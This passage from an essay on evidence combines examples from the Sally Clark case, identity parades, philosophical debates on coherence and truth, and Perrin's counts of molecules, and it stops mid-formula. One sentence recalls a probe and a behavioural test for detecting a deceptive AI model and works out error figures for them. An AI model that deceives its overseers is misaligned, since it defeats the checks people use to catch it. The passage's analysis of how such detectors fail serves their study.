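Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection, but after examining Harry he concluded that Christopher showed signs of smothering. His revised opinion about Christopher therefore depended partly on his opinion about Harry. Once the undisclosed results raised doubt about whether Harry had been murdered, the court held that the verdict on Christopher was unsafe too.

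### A second report that may be a copy

Williams looked at Christopher's case again, so his second opinion did more than repeat the first, but it was not independent of it. In a simple model of such cases, the second source copies the first with probability c and otherwise reports independently, with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f.

If the first report is positive, the second can be positive in two ways. It may be a copy, with probability c, or it may be an independent positive. An independent positive has probability (1 − c)s if the hypothesis is true and (1 − c)f if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the second report, given the first, is therefore:

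[c + (1 − c)s] / [c + (1 − c)f]

The table gives this ratio for an ordinary second source and for one with a very low false-positive rate. Both sources have a sensitivity of 0.8.

| Probability of copying | Ratio if f = 0.1 | Ratio if f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 10% chance of copying roughly halves the ratio for the ordinary source, but divides the ratio for the accurate source by almost 100. The top of the fraction is never more than 1 and the bottom is never less than c, the chance of copying, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/c. If there is one chance in ten that an expert repeated a colleague's opinion, the expert's agreement can multiply the odds by at most 10, however good the expert is. Finding out whether the two spoke may be more useful than finding a better expert.

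As with the look-alike tickets, testing the second source alone may not reveal the problem. If both sources have the same error rates and the second copies negative reports too, c doesn't affect its overall error rates. But if f = 0.1, c = 0.1 and the hypothesis is false, the second source is wrong in 19% of the cases where the first is wrong, instead of 10%.

### When dependence helps

Dependence doesn't always weaken the evidence from agreement, as the two students' matching answers showed. Suppose again that s is 0.8 and f is 0.1, but that the second source copies half the time when the hypothesis is false and never when it is true. Its ratio given a positive first report falls from 8 to 1.45. If it instead copies half the time only when the hypothesis is true, the ratio rises to 9. In both cases the two sources agree more often than independent ones would. Dependence weakens the evidence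 when the first positive makes the second more likely by a larger factor if the hypothesis is false than if it is true, and strengthens it when the factor is larger if the hypothesis is true.

The gain can be much larger when methods miss most true cases. Imagine two blood tests for a cancer, each of which detects 10% of patients and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If the tests were conditionally independent, two positives would have a joint ratio of 100. Now suppose that both tests detect the same 10% of patients, those with advanced tumours, while their false alarms remain independent. Both are then positive for 10% of patients and for 1 in 10,000 healthy people, and the joint ratio is 1,000. (The price is that a second negative result now tells the doctor less, because both tests miss the same patients.)

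Dependence between false alarms can also help, if one method tends to be right where the other is wrong. Suppose a conservation team is looking for a rare owl with a heat camera and a sound recorder. On still nights the camera sometimes mistakes a warm rock for a bird, and on windy nights the recorder sometimes mistakes a creaking branch for a call. Each device gives a false alarm on 10% of nights without an owl. If the false alarms were independent, both devices would be wrong on 1% of those nights. But few nights are both still and windy, so perhaps both are wrong on only 0.1%. Two positive results are then ten times as strong as they would be if the false alarms were independent.

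On Hill's figures, one cot death makes another 5 to 10 times as likely, and one murder makes another about 170 times as likely. Dawid had also squared a homicide rate, to show that Meadow's style of argument could equally "exclude" murder. Squaring both of Hill's rates, which treats the deaths as independent, makes two cot deaths 277 times as likely as two murders. Allowing for dependence in both reduces that ratio to between 8 and 16. Correcting only the cot death figure therefore helps Clark, but correcting both leaves her worse off than squaring both. Sesardic was right to insist that correcting the murder figure matters, although his own figure for repeat killings is very uncertain.

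The prosecution also relied on similarities between the two deaths. The babies were about the same age, both collapsed at about 9:30 in the evening after a feed, and Clark had been alone with each of them. The Court of Appeal thought these and other similarities had little or no significance. Young babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks and spend much of their time alone with their mothers, so the same pattern could easily occur in an innocent family. The court accepted only two of the seven similarities on the prosecution's list as relevant, and only if the evidence for them was sound. These were the signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury.

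### Unanimous witnesses at an identity parade

With more than two reports, a shared error can mean that further agreement makes a conclusion *less* probable, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues showed in *Too good to be true* (2016). Their main example is an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the criminal out of a line of people. The police repeat the parade with several witnesses, and all of them pick the suspect.

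Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 48% of the subjects failed to identify him, so a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time. When he was absent, 80% still picked somebody. Gunn and colleagues assumed that these people chose at random among the six people in the line-up, so a witness picks an innocent suspect 13.3% of the time. One identification at a fair parade therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.9.

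They then allowed for a small chance that the parade is biased. For instance, the suspect might be the only person who fits the description, or the officers might steer witnesses towards him. At a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. In the model, the bias affects all the witnesses or none, and half of all suspects are guilty.

The table follows 20,000 suspects, of whom 1% face a biased parade, and counts those whom every witness has picked so far.

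| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilty, fair parade | Innocent, fair parade | Guilty, biased parade | Innocent, biased parade | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 5,148 | 1,320 | 90 | 90 | 79% |
| 2 | 2,677 | 176 | 81 | 81 | 91% |
| 3 | 1,392 | 23 | 73 | 73 | 94% |
| 5 | 376 | 0 | 59 | 59 | 88% |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 59% |

At a fair parade, almost no innocent suspect is picked by all of the first few witnesses. Nearly every innocent suspect who is picked by all of them had a biased parade, and adding more witnesses does little to clear him. But each new witness at a fair parade has a 48% chance of failing to pick a guilty suspect. A long unanimous run is therefore unusual even for the guilty unless the parade was biased, and identifications at a biased parade are not evidence of guilt. The probability of guilt peaks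 at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

On the same figures, a witness who fails to pick the suspect can strengthen the case against him. With a 1% chance of bias, three identifications out of three give odds of about 15 to 1 that he is guilty. If a fourth witness also picks him, the odds fall to 11 to 1. If the fourth witness doesn't, they rise to 24 to 1, because a failure is much less likely at a biased parade than at a fair one. The failure is also evidence that he is innocent, but here the evidence that the parade was fair outweighs it.

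Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that normally had 23 judges in capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to condemn him. The Talmud's explanation is that the court must postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points in his favour. To model this rule, Gunn and colleagues took error rates from research on modern juries and assumed that each judge at a biased trial votes to convict with probability 95%. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is about 99% when 20 judges vote to convict, 79% when 22 do, and 59% when all 23 do. They warn that the exact values are unlikely to be right, partly because judges talk to one another.

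The model of the parade is simplified too. Real bias comes in degrees, and the police may run a fair parade for one witness and an unfair one for another. In the model, a biased parade also provides no information about guilt. If it still picked out guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones, the probability of guilt would fall at first but eventually rise again as the number of witnesses grew. The point at which confidence peaks therefore depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Under any of these assumptions, unanimous verdicts from an unreliable procedure need an explanation, and a fault in the procedure may be a better one than the truth of the verdict.

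### The limit set by a common fault

A shared fault also limits how strongly agreement can support a hypothesis. Let b be the probability of a fault that makes every report positive, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability that all the reports are positive is then at least b if the hypothesis is false, and at most 1 if it is true. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/b, however many reports there are and however accurate each is when the fault is absent.

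At the biased parade a witness picks the suspect only 90% of the time, but the same limit holds, and it becomes tighter as witnesses are added. For n unanimous witnesses, the joint ratio is:

[b × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − b) × 0.52ⁿ] / [b × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − b) × 0.133ⁿ]

Leaving out the last term, which represents innocent suspects at fair parades, makes the denominator smaller and the fraction larger. The true ratio must therefore be less than:

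1 + [(1 − b) / b] × (0.52 / 0.9)ⁿ

This equals 1/b when n is 0 and shrinks towards 1 as n grows. For b = 1%, it falls from 100 with no witnesses to 34 with two, 20 with three and 1.4 with ten. It falls because an honest witness picks a guilty suspect less often than a witness at a biased parade picks the suspect, guilty or not.

Gunn and colleagues found the same kind of limit in cryptography, where programs often need to check that a large number is prime. A standard test accepts a non-prime number at most one time in four, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number, and Gunn and colleagues estimated the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. After about 21 rounds, the memory error is the larger risk, and further rounds on the same machine barely help. They recommend memory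 that corrects its own errors.

With only two reports, the effect of a fault depends mainly on how often both would be wrong by coincidence. Two witnesses at a fair parade both pick an innocent suspect about 1.8% of the time. A 1% chance of bias therefore lowers the joint ratio only moderately, from 15 to 11. The probe and behavioural test in the first section each had a false-positive rate of 8%, so both would flag an innocent model by coincidence 0.64% of the time. Adding a 1% chance of a fault that triggers both lowers their joint ratio from 100 to 39, and the probability of deception after two positives falls from 67% to 45%.

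The loss is much greater for accurate methods, because they seldom agree on a false conclusion by coincidence. Suppose two laboratories use different methods to test blood from the same tube. Each detects 80% of cases and gives a false positive for 0.1% of healthy patients, so two positives would have a joint ratio of 640,000 if the errors were independent. But if contamination gets into the tube in 1% of cases and makes both tests positive, the joint ratio is only 64. One positive alone has a ratio of 73, so the second laboratory's agreement makes the disease slightly less probable than it was after the first result. As with the long run of identifications, two positives are more likely from a contaminated tube (100%) than from an uncontaminated tube of a sick patient's blood (64%).

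Anyone who claims that an agreement multiplies the odds by 1,000 is therefore claiming that a fault of this kind occurs less than once in 1,000 cases. To support that at the usual 95% confidence level, investigators would need to run both methods on about 3,000 cases in which the hypothesis was known to be false, and find that the two never gave a false positive together. With the same result from 300 cases, they could only just rule out a shared fault rate of 1%.

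Removing the fault is usually easier than measuring it. If the doctor draws a separate tube for each laboratory and the tubes are contaminated independently, two positives have a joint ratio of about 5,300 instead of 64. A third laboratory's positive result from the original tube would lower the ratio from 64 to about 52.

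## Witness stories that fit together: what coherence shows about truth

Witnesses often supply different pieces of a story instead of repeating one another. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines a robbery inquiry in which one dubious witness puts John at the scene, a second says he has a gun, and a third says he transferred a large sum to his bank account shortly afterwards. Most of us would become fairly confident that John did it, although we wouldn't have trusted any of the three alone. The statements are coherent, which means they fit together or support one another. Philosophers disagree about how far coherence is a sign of truth.

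The modern debate goes back to C. I. Lewis's *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same circumstantial story". He held that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even if it was improbable beforehand and each report alone does little to confirm it. He reasoned, as in the case of the two lottery witnesses, that separate false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same story. Lewis applied the same argument to memory. An apparent memory from the age of five deserves little trust alone, but he thought it could become highly probable if enough such memories fit together.

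Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each becomes more probable once we assume the rest. Olsson describes a murder case in which this definition fails. Suppose all students and nobody else like parties, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and very few students are in their eighties. Separate reports say that the suspect is a student, that he likes parties, that he is in his eighties and that he watches birds. These four statements are congruent because each follows from one of the others, even though the first two make the last two very unlikely.

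Later philosophers therefore looked for a measure of how coherent a set of statements is. One simple measure is overlap, the probability that all the statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Another, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999, divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Both depend only on the statements' content and probabilities, not on who made them.

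### A longer story can be less probable

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. In their example, which Olsson retells, a detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive, and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but there are more of them, and adding a belief to a set can never make it more probable that everything in the set is true.

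Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that the detective has new evidence as well as a new belief, and that the probability of the longer story should reflect that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with a simpler case. Jane reports that a pet called Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These reports fit badly together until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin.

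Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 pets. Ten are flightless birds, of which eight are penguins. Another 490 are birds that fly, 490 are flightless non-birds, and 10 are non-birds that fly. Each source always confirms a true statement and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time, independently of the others. Jane and Carl would both give positive reports for about 108 of the pets and be right about 10 of them, so their story has a probability of 9%. All three sources would give positive reports for about 18 pets and be right about 8, so the longer story has a probability of 44%. Before any reports, the longer story was less probable than the shorter one, at 0.8% against 1%.

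Rick's report helps so much because if either Jane or Carl is wrong, Rick must be wrong too. Klein and Warfield were still right that, for a fixed body of evidence, adding a claim can make a story more coherent but less probable, as it would if a detective merely invented a twin. Even after all three reports, Tweety is slightly more likely to be a flightless bird (46%) than a penguin.

### Three reports that change places

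A fairer test is to compare two stories from equally good sources and ask whether the more coherent one is always more probable. Bovens and Hartmann model such comparisons in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), assuming that each source reports only what it has observed. In their example, one source says that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports would be no evidence for the story if the second and third sources had also seen only the jacket and guessed the rest.

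All the sources have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate. Let x be the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity, so that a source with a likelihood ratio of 10 has an x of 0.1. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the n statements are false. If i statements are false, then for all n reports to be positive, i sources must be wrong and the other n − i right. Each false statement therefore multiplies the probability of getting all the reports by x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the whole story is true, given all the reports, is:

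a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

If the witnesses all say the same thing, their statements are either all true or all false, so only a₀ and aₙ are above zero. The formula then multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio once for each witness, as in the lottery.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two stories of three statements each. Both have a prior probability of 5%, but they differ in how they are likely to be wrong. The table shows 1,000 cases of each story and counts those in which all three reports are positive, assuming that the sources never miss a true statement. (A lower sensitivity would shrink all these counts in the same proportion.)

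| Number of false statements | A, before reports | B, before reports | A, x = 0.5 | B, x = 0.5 | A, x = 0.1 | B, x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 700 | 25 | 175 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 550 | 50 | 69 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the story is true | 5% | 5% | 17% | 15% | 61% | 65% |

Story A is more probable if the sources are poor, and story B is more probable if they are good. Good sources seldom make two mistakes in the same case, so the comparison depends mostly on how often exactly one statement is false, which is rarer in B. Poor sources often make two mistakes, and cases where exactly two statements are false are far more common in B. The two stories are equally probable at x = 0.2, where each report has a likelihood ratio of 5.

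By the overlap measure, A is about twice as coherent as B (0.11 against 0.05). Shogenji's measure also favours A, by 2.2 to 0.7, if the three statements in each story are equally probable. Both measures therefore pick the less probable story when the sources are good. A measure that favoured B would pick the less probable story when the sources are poor. Any measure that ranks one story above the other makes one of these errors, because coherence depends only on the content of the stories and so cannot change with x, which depends only on the sources.

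Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points out a gap in this argument, which is that a measure could give A and B the same degree of coherence and so never rank the less probable story higher. But Bovens and Hartmann treat coherence, reliability and the prior as determining how strongly we should believe a story. If so, two equally coherent stories with the same prior and equally reliable sources should be equally probable, and A and B are equally probable only at x = 0.2.

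With two reports, the reversal can't happen if a₀ is the same for both stories and the sources are equally reliable. The remaining probability is divided between one false statement and two. Since x is larger than x², two positive reports are more likely when one statement is false than when both are. The story with the smaller a₁ is therefore more probable however reliable the sources are. A third report makes the reversal possible because one story can have a lower probability of exactly one false statement than the other, but a higher probability of exactly two.

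Both conditions matter. If the priors may differ, the order of two-statement stories can also reverse as x changes. In an example from Bovens and Hartmann, one story has (a₀, a₁, a₂) = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The first is more probable at x = 0.5, by 35% to 29%, but the second is more probable at x = 0.1, by 85% to 74%. If one source is more reliable than the other, a story's probability also depends on which of its two statements is more likely to be false.

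Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some pairs of stories cannot be ranked by coherence. They compare a story's probability after the witnesses report it with the probability it would have had if its statements had all been equivalent and its prior probability the same. One story is more coherent than another only if it does better on this comparison at every level of witness reliability.

They illustrate this with witnesses who each say which squares on a map of Tokyo might contain a corpse. Suppose there are 100 equally likely squares. Two witnesses who name 11 squares each and have 10 in common are more coherent than two who name 36 each and have one in common. But if one pair name 20 squares each and have 10 in common, and another pair name 23 each and have 12 in common, neither pair is more coherent than the other. The second pair does slightly better if the witnesses are reliable, and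 the first does slightly better if they are unreliable. Few people would have a firm opinion about that comparison, so leaving such stories unranked is only a minor drawback.

The reversals may also be uncommon. *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007) argues that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible guide to it. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations for the paper, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one under almost all the established measures of coherence. In the table, choosing between A and B changes the probability by 2 to 4 percentage points, while improving the sources from x = 0.5 to x = 0.1 raises it by more than 40. An investigator with time for only one more inquiry should usually find out how good the sources are.

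### When nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are

Bovens and Hartmann assume in their argument that we know how reliable the sources are. Lewis was interested in witnesses whose reliability is uncertain, so that their agreement can change how reliable we think they are. Olsson proved a separate impossibility result for such witnesses, and the result also appears in his book *Against Coherence* (2005).

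In his model, two witnesses make the same statement, which has a prior probability h. Each witness is either completely reliable or pays no attention to the facts. The probability that a witness is reliable is r, and it doesn't depend on whether the statement is true or on the other witness. An unreliable witness makes the statement with probability h whether or not it is true, much as if he had picked a lottery ticket at random. A witness therefore makes the statement with probability r + (1 − r)h if it is true and (1 − r)h if it is false. The odds after both reports are:

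[h / (1 − h)] × [1 + r / ((1 − r)h)]²

Lowering h, like adding tickets to the lottery, reduces the prior odds but also makes a chance agreement less likely. The value of r determines which effect is larger. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects. In one case both witnesses say that Steve did it, and in the other both say that Steve, Martin or David did it.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | What both witnesses say | Prior probability | Probability after both reports | Chance that each witness is reliable, after both reports |
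|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Steve | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | Steve, Martin or David | 30% | 45% | 12% |
| 50% | Steve | 10% | 93% | 85% |
| 50% | Steve, Martin or David | 30% | 89% | 68% |

The vaguer statement ends up more probable if the witnesses are probably unreliable, and the more specific one does if they have an even chance of being reliable. Shogenji's measure gives agreement on Steve a coherence of 10 and agreement on the three names a coherence of 3.3, so in the first two rows the less probable statement gets the higher score. The same would happen in the last two rows with a measure that ranked the statements the other way.

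Olsson shows that the same thing can happen with any two different priors below 1/2. For a given r, the probability after both reports is lowest when h = r / (1 + r), and rises as h moves away from this point. If r is 10%, the lowest point is at 9%, and both priors are above it, so the statement with the higher prior remains more probable. If r is 50%, the lowest point is at 33%, and both priors are below it, so the statement with the lower prior becomes more probable. For any two priors below 1/2, a low enough r produces the first result and a high enough r the second. The proof then deals with higher priors by comparing each of them with one below 1/2. It applies to every measure except those, like overlap, that give every case of perfect agreement the same score, and these can't help us decide which perfect agreement to trust more.

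Olsson's result needs only two witnesses, while Bovens and Hartmann's needs three when the prior is fixed. But Olsson has to let the prior vary, because if the two cases had the same prior and the same level of agreement, every measure would give them the same coherence.

Philosophers disagree about whether the prior should be allowed to vary, and Olsson has changed his mind about it. In 2000 he and Bovens imagined two witnesses who say that a dog died of witchcraft, and two others who say that it died of cancer and of pneumonia. The first two agree completely, but the second two are more believable because witchcraft was so improbable to begin with. Bovens and Olsson took this to show that a fair comparison must hold the prior fixed. By 2002 Olsson thought the prior should be allowed to vary, because on some measures, including Shogenji's, coherence itself depends on the prior.

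The two results also differ in whether they affect how strongly agreement supports a statement. In Olsson's model, the joint likelihood ratio of the two reports is always higher for the more specific statement. When r is 10%, it is 4.5 for Steve and 1.9 for the three names. The vaguer statement ends up more probable only because it started at 30%. Olsson's reversal affects how probable a statement is after the reports, but not how strongly their agreement supports it. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, both stories start at 5%, so the reversal affects the strength of the support too.

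### What coherence says about the witnesses

In the last column of the table, the more specific agreement always makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable. Two people who ignore the facts will seldom both name Steve, so if they do, they have probably paid attention. Olsson and Stefan Schubert argued in 2007 that coherence can be a guide to the reliability of sources even when it isn't a guide to the truth of what they say. They showed that this holds for some measures of coherence in a basic case. This could help an investigator who wants to ask the same witnesses about something else. But Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence is a guide to reliability in all cases.

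The philosophers Gregory Wheeler and Richard Scheines also turn to reliability, but they question the assumptions behind the impossibility results. They doubt that we should always treat reports as conditionally independent, or that coherence should depend only on what the reports say. Their concern with how the reports came about fits the earlier example of a witness who sometimes copies another. The value of his matching report depended on when he copied, even though the content of the reports was the same.

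The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that coherence would lose much of its significance if it were no longer a property of what the reports say. That is a serious loss for philosophers who want to defend beliefs without knowing where they came from, but it matters less to investigators, who usually have to ask how their reports came about anyway.

Other critics, including Meijs and Douven (2007), challenge the conditions that the proofs hold fixed. More coherence may always mean higher probability if we compare only stories that are alike in enough other ways. But each added condition leaves fewer stories to compare, and with enough conditions the claim becomes true by definition.

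### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility before agreement can help. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour replied that Lewis's own example shows otherwise. If the witnesses are independent and their stories fit together well enough, he argued, truth-telling will eventually be the only available explanation for their agreement. BonJour was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit with other beliefs rather than by a secure foundation. If he was right, beliefs with no support of their own could still support one another.

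Under the usual definitions, Lewis was right. A witness whose report doesn't change the probability of a hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the witnesses are conditionally independent, we multiply their ratios, so the combined ratio is also 1. Olsson proved the same for witnesses who report different facts. In Bovens and Hartmann's formula, worthless sources have an x of 1, so the denominator equals 1 and the probability stays at a₀, however coherent the story is.

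The argument depends on full conditional independence, but Lewis's weaker definition required only that one report not make another more likely if the hypothesis is *false*. The answers of the two students who may have copied from each other satisfy that condition, and they are evidence of copying only when taken together. Individually worthless reports can therefore support a hypothesis together if they are related in the right way. *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007), by Michael Huemer, derives a general condition for such support.

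Huemer published a version of the argument against BonJour in 1997, but withdrew it in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). He now thinks "no individual credibility" should mean that a report doesn't change the probability of what it says when we know the other witness *didn't* confirm it. He also replaces conditional independence with the condition that, once the first witness has reported something, the second is more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. With these changes, two witnesses without individual credibility can raise the probability of what they say by agreeing.

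Suppose both witnesses confirm a hypothesis 30% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Whether or not it is true, each witness is the only one to confirm it 20% of the time. A report that the other witness fails to confirm has a likelihood ratio of 1, and two matching reports have a ratio of 3. But before we ask the second witness, the first witness's report has a probability of 50% if the hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false, a ratio of 1.67. In general, if a second report would raise the probability and its absence would return it to the prior, the first report must already have raised it. Huemer's conditions are consistent, but they describe witnesses who are credible in Lewis's sense.

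Duddy (2014) argues in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the impossibility results don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. In a simple example, two witnesses are each equally likely to be honest or a liar. An honest witness gets everything right. A liar always gives the wrong answer about whether the butler did it, and picks the colour of the getaway car at random from 100 equally likely colours. One witness's accusation is no evidence against the butler. But if both witnesses accuse him and say the car was maroon, either both are honest or both are liars, and two liars would match on the colour only one time in 100. The odds that the butler did it therefore rise by a factor of 100.

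This agreement supports the butler's guilt, although neither report does so alone. The support depends on the witnesses' credibility about the colour of the car, since either report alone would raise the probability that the car was maroon from 1% to just over 50%. The reports are also not independent given only whether the butler did it, because the car's true colour affects what both witnesses say if they are honest.

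Part of the disagreement with BonJour may come from two meanings of "credibility". William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that each report leave the hypothesis with a probability of 50%. If the hypothesis started at 1 in 1,000, a report that raises it to 50% is very strong evidence, and two such reports together make it almost certain. Lydia McGrew's *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism* (2015) distinguishes a proposition's probability from its power to confirm something else. Lewis's argument requires each report to have some power to confirm, and a report of something very improbable can have it.

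Some philosophers would rather not use probability here. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence sorts statements into accepted and rejected to satisfy as many constraints as possible. One constraint is that a hypothesis and the evidence it explains should normally be accepted or rejected together. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021) examines the impossibility results using Thagard's model and argues that the case against BonJour doesn't apply to that model. But Thagard gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, which is closer to Lewis's position than to BonJour's.

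Lewis's claim survives only in part. Agreement between independent witnesses amplifies whatever credibility they already have, and even a tiny amount is sufficient if there are enough witnesses. Raising a hypothesis from 1 in 1,000 to 99% takes five independent witnesses if each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, 121 if the ratio is 1.1, and 1,156 if it is 1.01. If the ratio is exactly 1, adding witnesses does not change the probability.

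The same figures count against Lewis's further view that we needn't know *how* credible our memories are, as long as they have some credibility and fit together well enough. Ten agreeing reports, each with a ratio of 10, would make the hypothesis practically certain, while ten with a ratio of 1.1 would leave its probability below 0.3%. Even a very large number of agreeing witnesses could raise it to 99% only if there were less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault that would make them all agree whether or not the hypothesis is true.

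## Two instruments or one used twice: Perrin's molecules and the variety of evidence

Investigators who worry about a shared fault can switch to a method that works differently. The French physicist Jean Perrin took this approach in *Atoms* (1913), where he compared values of a single number that he and others had obtained from thirteen kinds of measurement. The values roughly agreed, and several prominent scientists who had resisted the atomic theory came to accept it. Philosophers still disagree about what the agreement proved and whether using a second method is always better than repeating the first.

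### Thirteen ways to count molecules

The number was Avogadro's number, N, which is how many molecules a standard quantity of any substance contains. Perrin's standard quantity was the mass that, as a gas, fills the same volume as 2 grams of hydrogen at the same temperature and pressure. Nineteenth-century chemists could compare the masses of different kinds of molecule, but they needed N to find the mass of a single molecule.

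Perrin's own measurements used Brownian movement, the restless motion of tiny grains suspended in a liquid. He assumed that a grain behaves like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion as the molecules around it. Gravity pulls the grains down while their motion spreads them out, so they become scarcer with height, as air does. If w is the weight of a grain in the liquid, the number of grains at height h compared with the number at the bottom is:

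n(h) / n(0) = e^(−Nwh / RT)

Here R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. The density of air takes kilometres to fall by half, but the concentration of Perrin's grains halved within a small fraction of a millimetre. He could therefore count them at different heights under a microscope and solve for N.

He also tracked individual grains. Albert Einstein had calculated in 1905 how far they should wander in a given time, and the larger N is, the less they wander. Other methods don't involve grains at all. Electrolysis shows how much electric charge a standard quantity of hydrogen ions carries, and dividing this by the charge of one ion gives N. These are seven of the thirteen values in Perrin's book:

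| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| How grains thin out with height | 68.3 |
| How far grains wander | 68.8 |
| How grains rotate | 65 |
| Scattering of light by fluids near their critical point | 75 |
| Spectrum of light from a hot black body | 64 |
| Electric charge given off in radioactive decay | 62.5 |

All thirteen were between 60 and 75, and the modern value is 60.2. The argument for molecules resembles the one about witnesses who name the same lottery ticket. If there were no molecules to count, the calculations would have no obvious reason to give similar answers. If, for illustration, stray values were spread evenly over ten powers of ten, only about 1% of them would fall between 60 and 75. Each further independent method that gave a value in this range would then multiply the odds that molecules exist by about 100.

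Perrin's methods for measuring N were not all independent. The calculations from the height of the grains and from their wandering both assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. If a grain really had twice that energy, both methods would give half the true value of N, and they would still agree. The close match between 68.3 and 68.8 therefore can't test this assumption, but comparing them with the value from radioactive decay can, because that value doesn't depend on grains.

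### Was it the agreement that mattered?

Van Fraassen argues in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008) that philosophers have misread the episode. Perrin assumed that matter consists of particles. Each of his calculations used the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, so the result counted as a measurement of N only if that theory applied. He also modelled molecules as hard, elastic spheres, although other physicists' research had already undermined that picture.

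In van Fraassen's view, the kinetic theory lacked "empirical grounding", and Perrin's achievement was to finish providing it. A theory is empirically grounded if measurements, together with the theory's own equations, can fix the value of every important quantity in it, and if different ways of fixing a value give the same answer. Perrin pointed out that N can be removed from the results. If one law gives N in terms of some measurable quantities and a second law gives it in terms of others, we can set the two expressions equal. This leaves a relation between, say, Brownian movement and the transmutation of radium, with no mention of molecules.

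Mayo (1986) also thinks theory was indispensable. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had treated Perrin's argument as an inference to the most probable cause of his results. Mayo replies that we can infer such a cause only by also inferring laws about how it produces the results.

But the calculations could have disagreed even if everyone accepted the equations, and an earlier set did disagree. The French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the vapour densities of mercury and sulphur in the 1820s, and his results seemed incompatible with Avogadro's hypothesis about gases. By 1836 he wanted to remove the word "atom" from chemistry. As with positive and negative test results, if disagreement counts against a theory, agreement must count at least a little in its favour.

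Van Fraassen could accept this and still question whether the agreement favours the existence of molecules. "Molecules exist" and "everything we can observe behaves as if molecules exist" both predict the agreement, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The agreement is strong evidence only against hypotheses on which the thirteen phenomena are unrelated. Most scientists who doubted the atomic theory wanted to know whether physics should pursue it or a rival, and the agreement helped answer that.

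The philosopher Robert Hudson raises a different objection in *Seeing Things* (2014), a book-length critique of arguments from agreement. He holds that Perrin relied mainly on his own experiments with grains, and compared other methods with them to check how good those methods were. That may well describe Perrin's reasoning, but when the methods agree, the agreement also supports his own result. If Perrin's best experiment alone gave odds of 20 to 1, agreement with a cruder, independent method that had a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise them to 60 to 1.

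### A second reading from the same instrument

Many scientists and philosophers accept the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis would explain the appeal of Perrin's argument, but Bovens and Hartmann found a counterexample to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

In a simplified version of their model, an instrument is sound with probability r, and a sound instrument is always right. A faulty one gives a positive reading with probability a, independently each time it is used. Neither r nor a depends on whether the hypothesis is true.

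Suppose we use one instrument twice and get two positive readings. If the hypothesis is true, either the instrument is sound or it is faulty and has guessed "positive" twice. If the hypothesis is false, it must be faulty. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

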